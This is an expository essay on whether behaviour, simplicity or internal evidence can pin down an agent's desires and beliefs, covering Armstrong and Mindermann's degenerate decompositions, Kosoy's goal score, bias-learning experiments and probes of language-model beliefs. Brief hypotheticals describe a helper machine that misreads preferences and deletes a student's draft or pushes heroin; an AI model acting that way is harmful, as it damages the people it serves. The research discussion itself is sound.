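Suppose a woman takes her umbrella when the forecast is for rain and leaves it when the forecast is dry. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that an observer can construct for any policy. The table applies them to hers, with an ordinary explanation for comparison (the names and the ordinary rewards are made up):

| Pair | Rewards if the forecast is rain | Rewards if the forecast is dry | How the planner chooses |
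|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Take 0, leave 0 | Take 0, leave 0 | Follows her policy whatever the rewards |
| Greedy | Take 1, leave 0 | Take 0, leave 1 | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Contrary | Take −1, leave 0 | Take 0, leave −1 | Picks the lowest immediate reward |
| Ordinary | Take 0.6, leave 0 | Take 0.6, leave 1 | Picks the highest immediate reward |

All four pairs produce the same behaviour. In the indifferent pair, the woman wants nothing and acts out of routine. In the greedy pair, she wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. In the contrary pair, she hates everything she does and makes the worst choice every time.

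With so few situations, every program is short and small differences in length mean little. The problem is serious when the policy belongs to a real person, because it covers a huge number of situations and has a very long description.

Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy. So the policy's shortest description can't be much longer than that of any pair that fits. Another short addition turns the program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the addition is a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, plus a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs therefore have descriptions that can't be much longer than that of the shortest pair that fits.

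"Much longer" depends on the language, so Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c*-reasonable if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its own negative, adds at most *c* bits to its description length. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the shortest pair that fits (Proposition 7).

### Opposite desires

The negative of a pair flips the sign of every reward and gives the person a planner that flips the signs back before choosing. The woman now wants to get wet and to carry umbrellas on dry days, but she always acts as someone with the opposite desires would, so her policy stays the same.

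Flipping the signs of a pair adds at most *c* bits to its description. Flipping them again restores the original pair and also adds at most *c* bits, so the lengths of the two descriptions differ by at most *c* bits (Proposition 8). This applies to every pair that fits, including the one that correctly describes what the person wants.

If we took the probabilities literally, a difference of only 10 bits would make the shorter pair about 1,000 times as probable as the other. But which pair is shorter can depend on the language used to describe them. One may be shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number, and the other in a language with a command for finding the smallest. The choice of language seems a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes getting wet.

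### What is proved and what is only argued

Proposition 7 shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest. The humanly sensible pair, meaning the one that matches our judgements about what the person wants and where she goes wrong, could still be the shortest.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the sensible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and that turning a policy into a degenerate pair adds 50:

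| | If the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the policy | If a shorter way exists |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | About 1,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Degenerate pairs | About 1,000,050 | 900,050 |
| Sensible pair | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proposition is true in both columns. In the middle column, the sensible pair starts out about 2⁵⁰ (roughly a million billion) times as probable as each degenerate pair. In the right-hand column, the degenerate pairs start out more probable, by a far larger factor.

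The size of *c* matters for the same reason. A reviewer of the earlier draft complained that *c* might be large and asked for an upper bound. The later version calls a language reasonable if *c* feels "intuitively low enough", but gives no upper bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the right-hand column is closer to the truth. They conjecture that the sensible pair is not close to the shortest (Conjecture 9), and they give three arguments for this.

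The main argument is that a sensible pair contains a lot of detail about biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair must imply that this bias exists, how strong it is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain none of this detail, because they imply that people either never make mistakes or always make the worst possible choice.

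This shows that the sensible pair is long, but the policy is long too. The woman's policy already includes how much she would pay for chocolate after seeing any number, but not the judgement that the number shouldn't have affected her. If the shortest program for her policy worked by applying a biased planner to a set of desires, we could find such judgements by compressing the policy, and they would add almost nothing to its length.

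Another argument is that such judgements depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about the observer's culture and history, which isn't in the policy. This argument is the strongest of the three, because there's no reason for the shortest description of one person's behaviour to include another person's standards.

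Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer desires from behaviour, without success. This is weak evidence that no simple way exists, as Armstrong and Mindermann partly concede. Physicists haven't found a complete theory of the universe either, and few people conclude from this that the true theory must be longer than its rivals.

The comparison with physics suggests another objection, that the same argument would discredit simplicity there too. A physicist splits the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. One could also split it into an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that happened next. If such degenerate splits don't discredit simplicity in physics, perhaps they shouldn't discredit it for inferring preferences.

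But the same physical laws operate in many places and at many times, so physicists can see what the laws do with many different inputs. A person's policy shows what her planner does with only one reward function, and nobody can give her planner another one to see what happens. This makes it harder to separate a person's planner from her reward function than to separate physical laws from their inputs, although it doesn't prove Conjecture 9.

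Proposition 8 doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest, a pair with exactly the opposite desires would be at most *c* bits longer.

### Beliefs are equally open

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's beliefs as part of the planner, along with her biases. Their argument also works if we separate the beliefs from the planner, although this extension is not in their paper.

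Suppose the planner takes two inputs, a reward function and an assignment of what the person believes in each situation. For any policy, there is a planner that ignores both inputs and returns that policy. So without assumptions about the planner, the person's behaviour rules out no beliefs.

Simplicity doesn't help much in identifying the woman's true preferences. We could say that she always believes it will snow, wants nothing and follows her routine. This description needs only her policy and a few extra bits, so it can't be much longer than the shortest one that fits her behavior.

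We can also construct false beliefs that affect every choice, so the problem remains even if a belief that never affects what she does isn't really a belief. Suppose she really expects whatever weather the forecast predicts, wants to stay dry and acts sensibly. We can swap rain and dry weather in her beliefs, and add a step to the planner that swaps them back before it chooses. Her desires and her policy are unchanged, but she now expects dry weather whenever the forecast is for rain, and always acts on the opposite of what she expects.

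As with opposite desires, swapping the beliefs twice restores the originals, so the two descriptions have nearly the same length. To exclude the swapped beliefs, we have to assume that people generally act on what they believe rather than on its opposite. That assumption about the planner is sensible, but we didn't get it from her behaviour or from simplicity.

### When simplicity counts as evidence

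In the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong distinguishes two uses of simplicity. We can use it to choose between theories that agree about everything seen so far but may disagree later, or to choose between theories that will always agree.

When theories may predict different behavior later, choosing the simpler one can protect an observer from overfitting, the mistake that the Akaike criterion guards against. Suppose the woman forgets her umbrella on one rainy Tuesday in March. We could say that she wants to stay dry and occasionally forgets, or that she wants to stay dry except on that date. The second attribution is more complicated and fits the record better, but only because we adjusted it to match the one time she forgot.

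Later behaviour can correct a mistaken preference for simplicity. The rule for updating is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the behaviour under A ÷ probability of the behaviour under B).

Suppose A is 10 bits shorter than B, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in its favour. When snow is forecast, the woman has a 10% chance of leaving her umbrella at home under A and a 90% chance under B. Each time she leaves it at home on a morning when snow is forecast, the odds for A fall by a factor of nine. After four such mornings, B is about six times as probable as A.

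If A and B predict the same behaviour in every situation, the fraction in the formula is always 1, so the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 however much we observe. Favouring the simpler description is then only an assumption we made at the outset, and we cannot use behaviour to check whether it was right.

Armstrong's example from physics is a theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. This theory is less plausible than general relativity, but a physicist could use either to make predictions. With preferences, the choice matters even when the predictions are identical, because someone may act on the preferences. A commenter on the post describes a person who drinks a lot of coffee. She may want all of it, or she may wish she drank less but be unable to wake up without it. Both explanations can predict the same behaviour, but a machine designed to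 help her would offer more coffee based on the first explanation and less based on the second.

The commenter also imagines a machine that infers that people want heroin, because they would seek it after trying it, and that they are mistaken not to try it. This inference can also match everything people do, given a suitable account of their errors.

Sober's logical argument for shorter claims doesn't apply either. It favours a claim over a longer one that includes it. The ordinary explanation of the woman's umbrella doesn't include the indifferent pair, because she wants to stay dry in the ordinary explanation and wants nothing in the indifferent pair. In Sober's terms, the pair denies that she has desires instead of being silent about them.

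### Describing the mechanism or limiting the computation

One reply is that we should look for the simplest description of what happens inside the person, not just of her policy. Many mechanisms can produce the same policy, so evidence about the mechanism can rule out explanations that fit the policy. For example, if her brain contains no table of routines, we can reject an explanation that has her looking up each action in one.

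However, even a complete description of her brain doesn't show which parts of it are desires. In a forum discussion, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't without a function that maps brain states to beliefs, preferences and biases. If we choose that function by simplicity alone, we get a new version of the indifferent pair, since few descriptions are shorter than "the whole brain is the planner, and the reward is zero".

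Another reply is that a brain has limited time and energy, so we should penalise slow programs as well as long ones. This seems to count against the greedy pair. Its planner has to check every action to find the one with the highest reward, and each check runs the whole policy again. With 1,000 actions, the planner takes about 1,000 times as long as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so a thousandfold increase in running time adds only about 10 bits. The other adds the running time itself, which penalises slow programs much more. They sketch a proof that neither removes the problem. The indifferent pair is fast because its planner runs the policy once and ignores the reward. The greedy and contrary pairs can also be fast if their planners can read the program that calculates the rewards,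 detect that it is only a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy directly.

They also reject some simpler remedies. Limiting only the reward function's length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as short as possible. Limiting only the planner's length doesn't exclude the greedy pair, whose planner is a short loop. One could require the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths, but then an observer could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest. For example, routine might make the woman take her umbrella when rain is forecast, while on dry days she leaves it behind because she wants to leave it behind.

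Like Proposition 7, these results show only that the degenerate pairs stay close to the best score. A limit on computation could still put the sensible pair ahead if planning for a few goals is the most efficient way to produce human behaviour, but nobody knows whether it is.

A more restrictive approach is to fix the planner in advance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a 2018 method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which favours goals with short descriptions but assumes that the agent nearly always takes the best action for its goal and otherwise errs at random. This assumption excludes the indifferent and contrary pairs. Simplicity can then favour "she wants to stay dry" over a long list of rewards for doing exactly what she does. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about her errors, and people's errors often aren't random.

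### Goals that are hard to serve so well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about what behaviour can reveal. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, she proposes looking for a simple goal that the agent's policy serves unusually well. In a simplified version, the observer scores each possible goal *U* as follows:

score = length of the shortest policy that serves *U* at least as well as the agent does − length of *U*.

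A goal scores high if it is easy to describe but hard to achieve as well as the agent does. The observer attributes to the agent a goal whose score is the highest or close to it.

For example, consider a strong chess program whose policy takes 10,000 bits to describe. With made-up lengths, the scores might be:

| Goal | Length of the goal | Shortest policy that serves it as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
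| Win at chess | 500 | 8,000 | 7,500 |
| Make exactly the moves that this program makes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lose at chess | 510 | 50 | −460 |

Kosoy points out that the goal in the second row, doing whatever the agent does, is about as long as the policy, so it gains nothing. The goals from the other degenerate explanations fail too. Every policy, including very short ones, serves an empty goal equally well. The program hardly ever loses, so a policy that makes the first legal move it finds serves the goal of losing at least as well as the program does. The rule can therefore distinguish a goal from its opposite, which description length alone can't do.

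In the full version, the observer infers the agent's goal and its starting beliefs about the world, which are a set of probabilities. The description length of these beliefs also counts against the score, so the rule selects the beliefs and the goal together.

Kosoy's method doesn't give a clear answer for every agent. An agent's score can't be much higher than the description length of its policy, so the woman's two rules about umbrellas can't produce a high score. Kosoy doesn't expect a stable answer for something like a rock, and hopes for one only when the score is very high.

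Even a very capable agent can get a low score. A short program could try every possible plan and carry out the one that best serves a given goal. It would perform extremely well, though it would take an impractically long time. Its description is hardly longer than the goal's, so the difference between the two, and therefore the score, is small. Kosoy accepts this objection from a commenter and treats the current definition as a toy model. She expects a realistic version to count computing time as well as length. The current definition also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can find the description length of every object.

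Kosoy also conjectured that a perfectly optimal agent's goal would be nearly unique. If one policy were optimal for two goals, then near any given course of events the goals could differ only in their units and zero point. The conjecture is false as she stated it. If an agent would never burn its house down, we can change how much it values everything that might happen after such a fire, and its policy will remain optimal as long as nothing that follows becomes attractive enough to make the fire worthwhile. Kosoy accepted a counterexample of this kind and thinks a revised conjecture might still be true.

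For people, the main difficulty is that the rule attributes to agents the goals they serve well. Someone who has tried to give up smoking for years may serve the goal of smoking regularly much better than the goal of stopping. Kosoy argues that when people learn about their irrational behaviour, they recognise it as irrational and act differently. A full policy would include how the smoker responds to advice or an offer of treatment, and those responses might raise the score of the goal of stopping. If she turned down every offer and kept smoking, the rule would probably imply that she wants to smoke, even if she sincerely wishes that she didn't.

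## Breaking ties with assumed biases, human judgement and internal evidence

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) also discuss someone who smokes every day and regrets it. They point out that an observer might predict her behaviour well and still be wrong about what she values. If neither fit nor simplicity reveals what she wants, the observer needs other information. This could come from what psychologists know about the mistakes people make, or from the judgement of ordinary people, who have a lifetime of practice at interpreting each other. If the agent is a machine, the observer can also look inside it.

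### Inferring desires, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues allow for two kinds of error. An agent can have false beliefs, which they represent as probabilities that the agent updates as it learns. It can also be inconsistent over time. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern, for example by dividing a reward that is *d* days away by 1 + *d*. At first, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.4. On the 30th day, they are worth 100 and 55.

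In one example, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. She can't simply have wanted a doughnut, because another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. An agent is "sophisticated" if it foresees this change of mind and "naive" if it doesn't.

If Alice is naive, an observer can use this to estimate how much she likes the café. Suppose, for example, that a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café is worth *c*. The nearer doughnut shop is 4 steps away in another direction, the one on her route is 5 steps away, and the café is 7 steps away. She sets off for the café only if *c*/8 is more than 6/5, so *c* must be above 9.6. When she is one step from the doughnut shop and three from the café, she gives in only if 6/2 is more than *c*/4, so *c* must be below 12. She therefore likes the café more than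 the doughnut shop, but less than twice as much.

Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. If there is a closed noodle shop on that route, another explanation for her walk is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

To compare such explanations, the observer describes each possible agent by its desires, its initial beliefs, how steeply it discounts the future, how random its choices are, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or neither. Evans and colleagues treat a limited range of values for each as equally likely at first, then use Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the behaviour. The method considers only agents that pursue their desires in one of these ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations don't arise.

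The starting probabilities still influence the answer. In one example, an agent eats at the doughnut shop on two trips and takes the long route to the café on a third. The method gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the café. This figure rises if the observer initially considers very random choices less likely. An observer who ignored time-inconsistency would conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts and treat the third trip as a random error.

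### The restaurant experiments

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

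In the second experiment, participants saw no earlier trips and didn't know whether the agent's information was accurate. They wrote their own explanations, 31 for a route like Alice's and 40 for one like Beth's with the noodle shop closed. False beliefs and simple preferences now scored higher than temptation, both among the participants and in the model. One participant wrote of the agent on Alice's route, "He did not know there was a closer location". The routes were nearly the same as before, so the participants' background knowledge seems to have determined which explanation they favoured.

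In the third experiment, 50 participants saw the two trips to the doughnut shop and the one to the café, and 54% of them judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59%, but the comparison is weak. The margin of error on the 54% is 7 points, so people in general may be evenly split. The 54% is also a share of participants, while the 59% is the probability the model gave to the agent preferring the café. If every participant had been 59% sure of that preference and had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have chosen the café. Still, the result shows that many people don't simply assume that an agent prefers whatever it chooses most often.

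### When the assumed biases are wrong

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. An observer who knows that people often underestimate how long a task will take will conclude that she wanted to meet the deadline. An observer who allows only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night. A machine that acted on the second interpretation might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

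Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn an agent's biases instead of assuming them. They simulated agents moving around grids in which seven squares had good or bad rewards. The agents were either optimal or had one of five biases, such as overconfidence or looking only a few steps ahead, and they simulated each kind with and without random errors. They trained a neural network to imitate how an agent plans, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour.

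Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows what the agent wants in some of the grids, or that the agent is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to plan optimally and then adjusted it to fit the agent.

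They judged each method by how much reward a perfect planner would earn for the agent if it relied on the inferred rewards. They also measured how often the method predicted the agent's moves after the walls of the grid had changed:

| Method | Reward earned, average for all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Moves predicted, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming the agent is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
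| Network, assuming the agent makes random errors | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learning the biases where rewards are known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learning biases and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learning biases and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation, assuming the agent is optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

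Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. For an agent that made random errors, the rewards a network inferred under the assumption that the agent was optimal earned only 8.5% of the maximum, compared with 90.7% under the correct assumption. But the learned planners were inexact. For an optimal agent, an exact calculation with the right assumption earned 98.1%, more than any of the networks.

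The last two rows of the table show that an attribution can predict an agent's moves well and still miss what the agent wants. The method that best predicted the optimal agent's moves recovered almost nothing about what it wanted, while the method that predicted them worst recovered nearly everything. Several moves are often equally good, so an observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict its next move. Still, an observer who chose the method with the best predictions would have chosen the one least useful for helping the agent.

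If the observer knows which bias an agent has, the bias can even break a tie. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole, with one possible reward in each of two directions. A rational agent would keep away from the hole whatever the rewards were, so an observer couldn't tell which reward it preferred. An optimistic agent would take the risk and head for the larger reward, which reveals its preference.

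### A negotiation model with only one answer

Another approach is to choose a family of models in which a change in beliefs can't compensate for a change in desires. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) does this for a game in which players trade coloured chips that they need to reach a goal. A proposer makes an offer, and a responder accepts it, accepts an outside offer instead, or refuses both. A proposer who makes a generous offer may want to be kind, or may wrongly believe that the responder would refuse anything less.

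In the model, the expected value of an offer is its value to the proposer multiplied by the probability she gives to the responder accepting it. In the simplest version, each offer has a single feature of size *x*, and its expected value is:

*wx* × 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*vx*) + *e*^(*z* − *vx*)).

Here *w* is how much she cares about the feature, *v* is how much she thinks the responder does, and *z* is how attractive she thinks the outside offer is.

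Suppose *w* and *v* are positive. When *x* is very large, she is almost certain that the responder will accept, so the expected value is close to *wx* and the observer can read *w* from the slope. For smaller offers, the shape of the curve depends on when she expects the responder to accept, and the observer can work out *v* and *z* from it. No other combination of the three numbers produces the same curve, so the model is identifiable.

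The proof applies to one type of proposer at a time and doesn't cover weights of zero. If *w* is zero, the proposer doesn't care about any offer and, like Eriksson and Hájek's monk, reveals nothing about her beliefs. If *v* is zero, she thinks the responder ignores what is on offer, and the tie returns because we could double the value she puts on every offer and halve the chance of acceptance without changing any prediction. The proof also relies on arbitrarily large offers, whereas real players could choose from only about 40 to 400 exchanges of chips.

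Ficici and Pfeffer fitted several versions of the model to 536 offers, which they collected from 69 players, and tested each version on offers that they had not used to fit it. A lower score means a better fit:

| What the model assumes about proposers | Score |
|---|---|
| They choose at random | 5.01 |
| They think responders want what they want | 4.50 |
| They have no beliefs about responders | 4.42 |
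| They have correct beliefs about responders | 4.09 |
| They have whatever beliefs fit best | 4.07 |

Assuming that proposers think responders are like themselves did worse than leaving out beliefs. Ficici and Pfeffer conclude that the players had slightly incorrect beliefs, but the evidence is weak, since the difference between the last two rows has a *p*-value of 0.07.

They also mention a third explanation for generous offers, that the proposer dislikes the risk of a refusal. Their model doesn't include risk aversion, so it would have to represent a cautious player as kind or mistaken. The model would still give a single answer, because identifiability means only that the answer is unique among the explanations the observer considers.

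### What people say about beliefs

The restaurant experiments used people's judgements to check a model, whereas Ying and colleagues' experiment with players who search boxes for keys studied the judgements themselves. They used six maps, with three versions of each, and asked participants to rank the statements about the player's beliefs by which felt "most natural to say".

Ying and colleagues calculated causal relevance from three numbers. Necessity is the probability that the player would have acted differently without the belief, and sufficiency is the probability that the player would have acted the same way with it. Normality, *N*, is how probable the belief was before the player's latest actions. The formula is:

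causal relevance = [(1 − *N*) × necessity]^*a* × [*N* × sufficiency]^*b*.

If the player has just looked into box 2 and found it empty, "she believes box 2 is empty" has an *N* of 1, so its causal relevance is zero. This matches the intuition that such a belief is too obvious to explain anything.

They then chose the weight of each factor, between 0 and 10, that made the model's rankings correlate best with the participants':

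| Factors in the model | Correlation | Accuracy weight | Informativity weight | Necessity weight (*a*) | Sufficiency weight (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.36 | 1.34 | – | – | – |
| Informativity | 0.43 | – | 7.72 | – | – |
| Causal relevance | 0.81 | – | – | 1.60 | 10.00 |
| Accuracy and informativity | 0.68 | 10.00 | 6.00 | – | – |
| Accuracy and causal relevance | 0.82 | 10.00 | – | 1.53 | 3.06 |
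| Informativity and causal relevance | 0.81 | – | 0.24 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| All | 0.82 | 10.00 | 0.09 | 1.22 | 2.43 |

A factor with a large weight isn't necessarily important, because the factors have different scales and several weights reached the upper limit of 10. Accuracy has the largest weight in the full model, yet adding it to causal relevance raises the correlation by only 0.01. The model based on causal relevance also correlated closely (0.81) with the one that combined accuracy and informativity, so the experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

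The participants agreed with each other even more than with the best model. When Ying and colleagues compared one half of the participants with the other, the average rankings had a correlation of 0.94. But this agreement doesn't show that the statements people favoured were true, since people can agree on a mistake, as many do in the bat-and-ball puzzle. To test whether people tend to favour true statements, researchers could program players with known beliefs and count how often the statement people rank first is correct.

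Agreement is a better justification if the aim is to communicate, because people can more easily understand and use an explanation they find natural. Agreement also matters more to an interpretationist who thinks that our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs helps to define what belief is. Neither reason gives us much confidence in people's judgements about machines, since people developed their habits of interpretation by dealing with other people. Evans and colleagues say that researchers need alternatives to human judgement as a standard for evaluating algorithms.

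### Why look inside

Two attributions that always predict the same behaviour can still describe different mechanisms. The robot that looks up its moves in a stored table makes the same moves as the robot that updates a ranking of places, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching them. But an engineer who opened up the second robot might find a state that changes when the robot sees that A is empty. If she changed that state back, the robot should return to A.

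Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Davidson allowed an interpreter to use only behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed all the physical facts. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person's brain, but engineers can have a nearly complete record of an AI system's computations. Chalmers proposes using such records for "thought logging", which would list a system's goals and beliefs as they change. For example, an entry might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and is 80% confident that moving its queen will achieve it.

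Such a log has to record more than which concepts are active. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system may be planning to kill humans or to avoid killing them. Even when we know the whole proposition, the system might believe it, want it or merely suppose it. An observer who wants to break a tie between belief and desire has to find out which attitude the system has.

Chalmers describes two principles for working out what an internal state represents. Under the first, which is based on information, a state represents cats if it is normally active when there are cats around. Under the second, which is based on use, a state represents cats if it leads the system to do things directed at cats. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. The use principle works better for those ideas but often leaves several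 interpretations open.

In an experiment with the board game Othello, researchers trained a network on the game and then trained a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal activity. The probe could detect whether a given square held a black piece. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe read "white", the network's moves changed to suit a white piece on that square. This is good evidence that the network used that activity as a record of the board.

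The researchers could train that probe because they knew where the pieces were. But for many questions about the world, nobody knows the right answer, and a probe trained on right answers may miss a system's false beliefs. Chalmers adds that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

### A consistency test that arbitrary features pass

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a language model's knowledge without knowing the right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and feeds the model one version that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". A probe reads the model's internal activity and gives each version a probability of being true. These are *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training tries to make this score as small as possible:

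[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]².

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second rewards the probe for being confident. The idea was that few things inside a model besides knowledge would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can get a perfect score of 0 by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when a question has an odd number of letters, and do the reverse when it has an even number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the score is 0.

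A probe with a perfect score keeps that score if we reverse all its answers, so the test can't distinguish what a model believes from the opposite. Burns and colleagues used known answers to decide which of the probe's two answers to read as "true".

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will produce them. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does, using film reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

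In another experiment, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes picked up her opinion instead. In a third, the task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt said that Alice always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. The probes differed only in their random starting values, but for texts about companies, almost half gave Alice's answer and the rest gave the right one.

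Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency tests to have similar problems, because a language model has to represent many people's beliefs to predict what they write, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own. They concede that they don't know exactly what their probes found. In the film review experiment, for example, a probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, not what Alice thought.

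Consistency was also one of McCarthy's criteria for a good assignment of beliefs. These results suggest that consistency alone is a poor tie-breaker, even when the observer can look inside the system.

### More standards for internal beliefs

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a language model's internal state is like a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

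| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about questions the model should be able to answer |
| Coherence | What we read from the state is logically consistent and doesn't depend on wording |
| Uniformity | We can read the state in the same way for different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the state to decide what to write |

Requiring accuracy is a version of the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, as the principle of humanity would, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. Accuracy is not enough, because a probe might detect what most Westerners believe, and those beliefs are usually true for the sentences researchers test. In their earlier work, probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not".

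Coherence has the problem that Farquhar and colleagues found. Uniformity would let researchers read a model's beliefs about subjects where the researchers themselves don't know the answers, but there is some evidence that models lack uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a model can represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about the same cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the standard of use by imagining a model that is told it is raining and asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then alters its internal activity so that a probe classifies "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the internal state as a belief. The standard is generally hard to apply because nobody knows the overall procedure that determines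 what a model writes.

Together, the four standards exclude many features that would meet one of them alone. But Herrmann and Levinstein don't show that at most one state could meet all four. They also say they chose the standards partly to be useful to researchers, and call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement. A state could function as a belief inside a model and still fail this requirement because we don't know how to read it.

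### Recent tests on language models

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. This matters because language models that make the same prediction can respond differently to later evidence, as *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found. The study gave nine models evidence about how often something happens, either as a list of outcomes or as a summary of the totals. An ideal reasoner would end up with the same belief in both cases. But in some of the larger models, a summary of 64 observations counted for up to five times as much as the full list.

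The researchers also altered the models' internal activity directly to produce the prediction that a list would have produced. In two of the smaller models, sixteen new observations undid the change, while a neutral passage of the same length did not. These ties were temporary, but an observer who compared only the models' current predictions would have missed the difference, so those predictions were an incomplete guide to the models' beliefs.

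Other studies use different tests for belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes to estimate where an agent in a small grid thinks it is, whether it thinks it has a key, and whether it thinks a door is open. It compares these estimates with the agent's actions, and separately asks the agent the same questions. If the probes, actions and answers disagree, an observer has to decide which reveals the belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a belief's strength by how easily researchers can decode it from the model's internal activity, and accepts that such a belief may not affect the final decision. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, a state that doesn't affect the decision may hardly count as a belief.

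*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes for truth may detect only whether a statement is coherent or likely. It also found that models' internal activity distinguished false statements that people in a particular era believed from other false statements. This distinction was almost unrelated to the one between true and false. A probe can therefore find a real difference inside a model that isn't the difference between what the model believes and what it doesn't.

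Researchers can also test belief attributions without examining a model's internals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's answers and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. It does for highly capable models, and they conclude that it is useful to describe these models as having beliefs. This result supports using the attributions to predict answers, but it doesn't show that the models contain a state that matches the inferred degree of belief.

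### Ties that remain

Internal evidence can also produce ties. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small neural networks for explanations of how they turned inputs into outputs. It found many different parts of a network that could each reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each part. Many incompatible explanations passed even strict tests that intervened on the networks. Larger networks may be different, but a complete record of a system's computations doesn't guarantee a unique account of what the system is computing.

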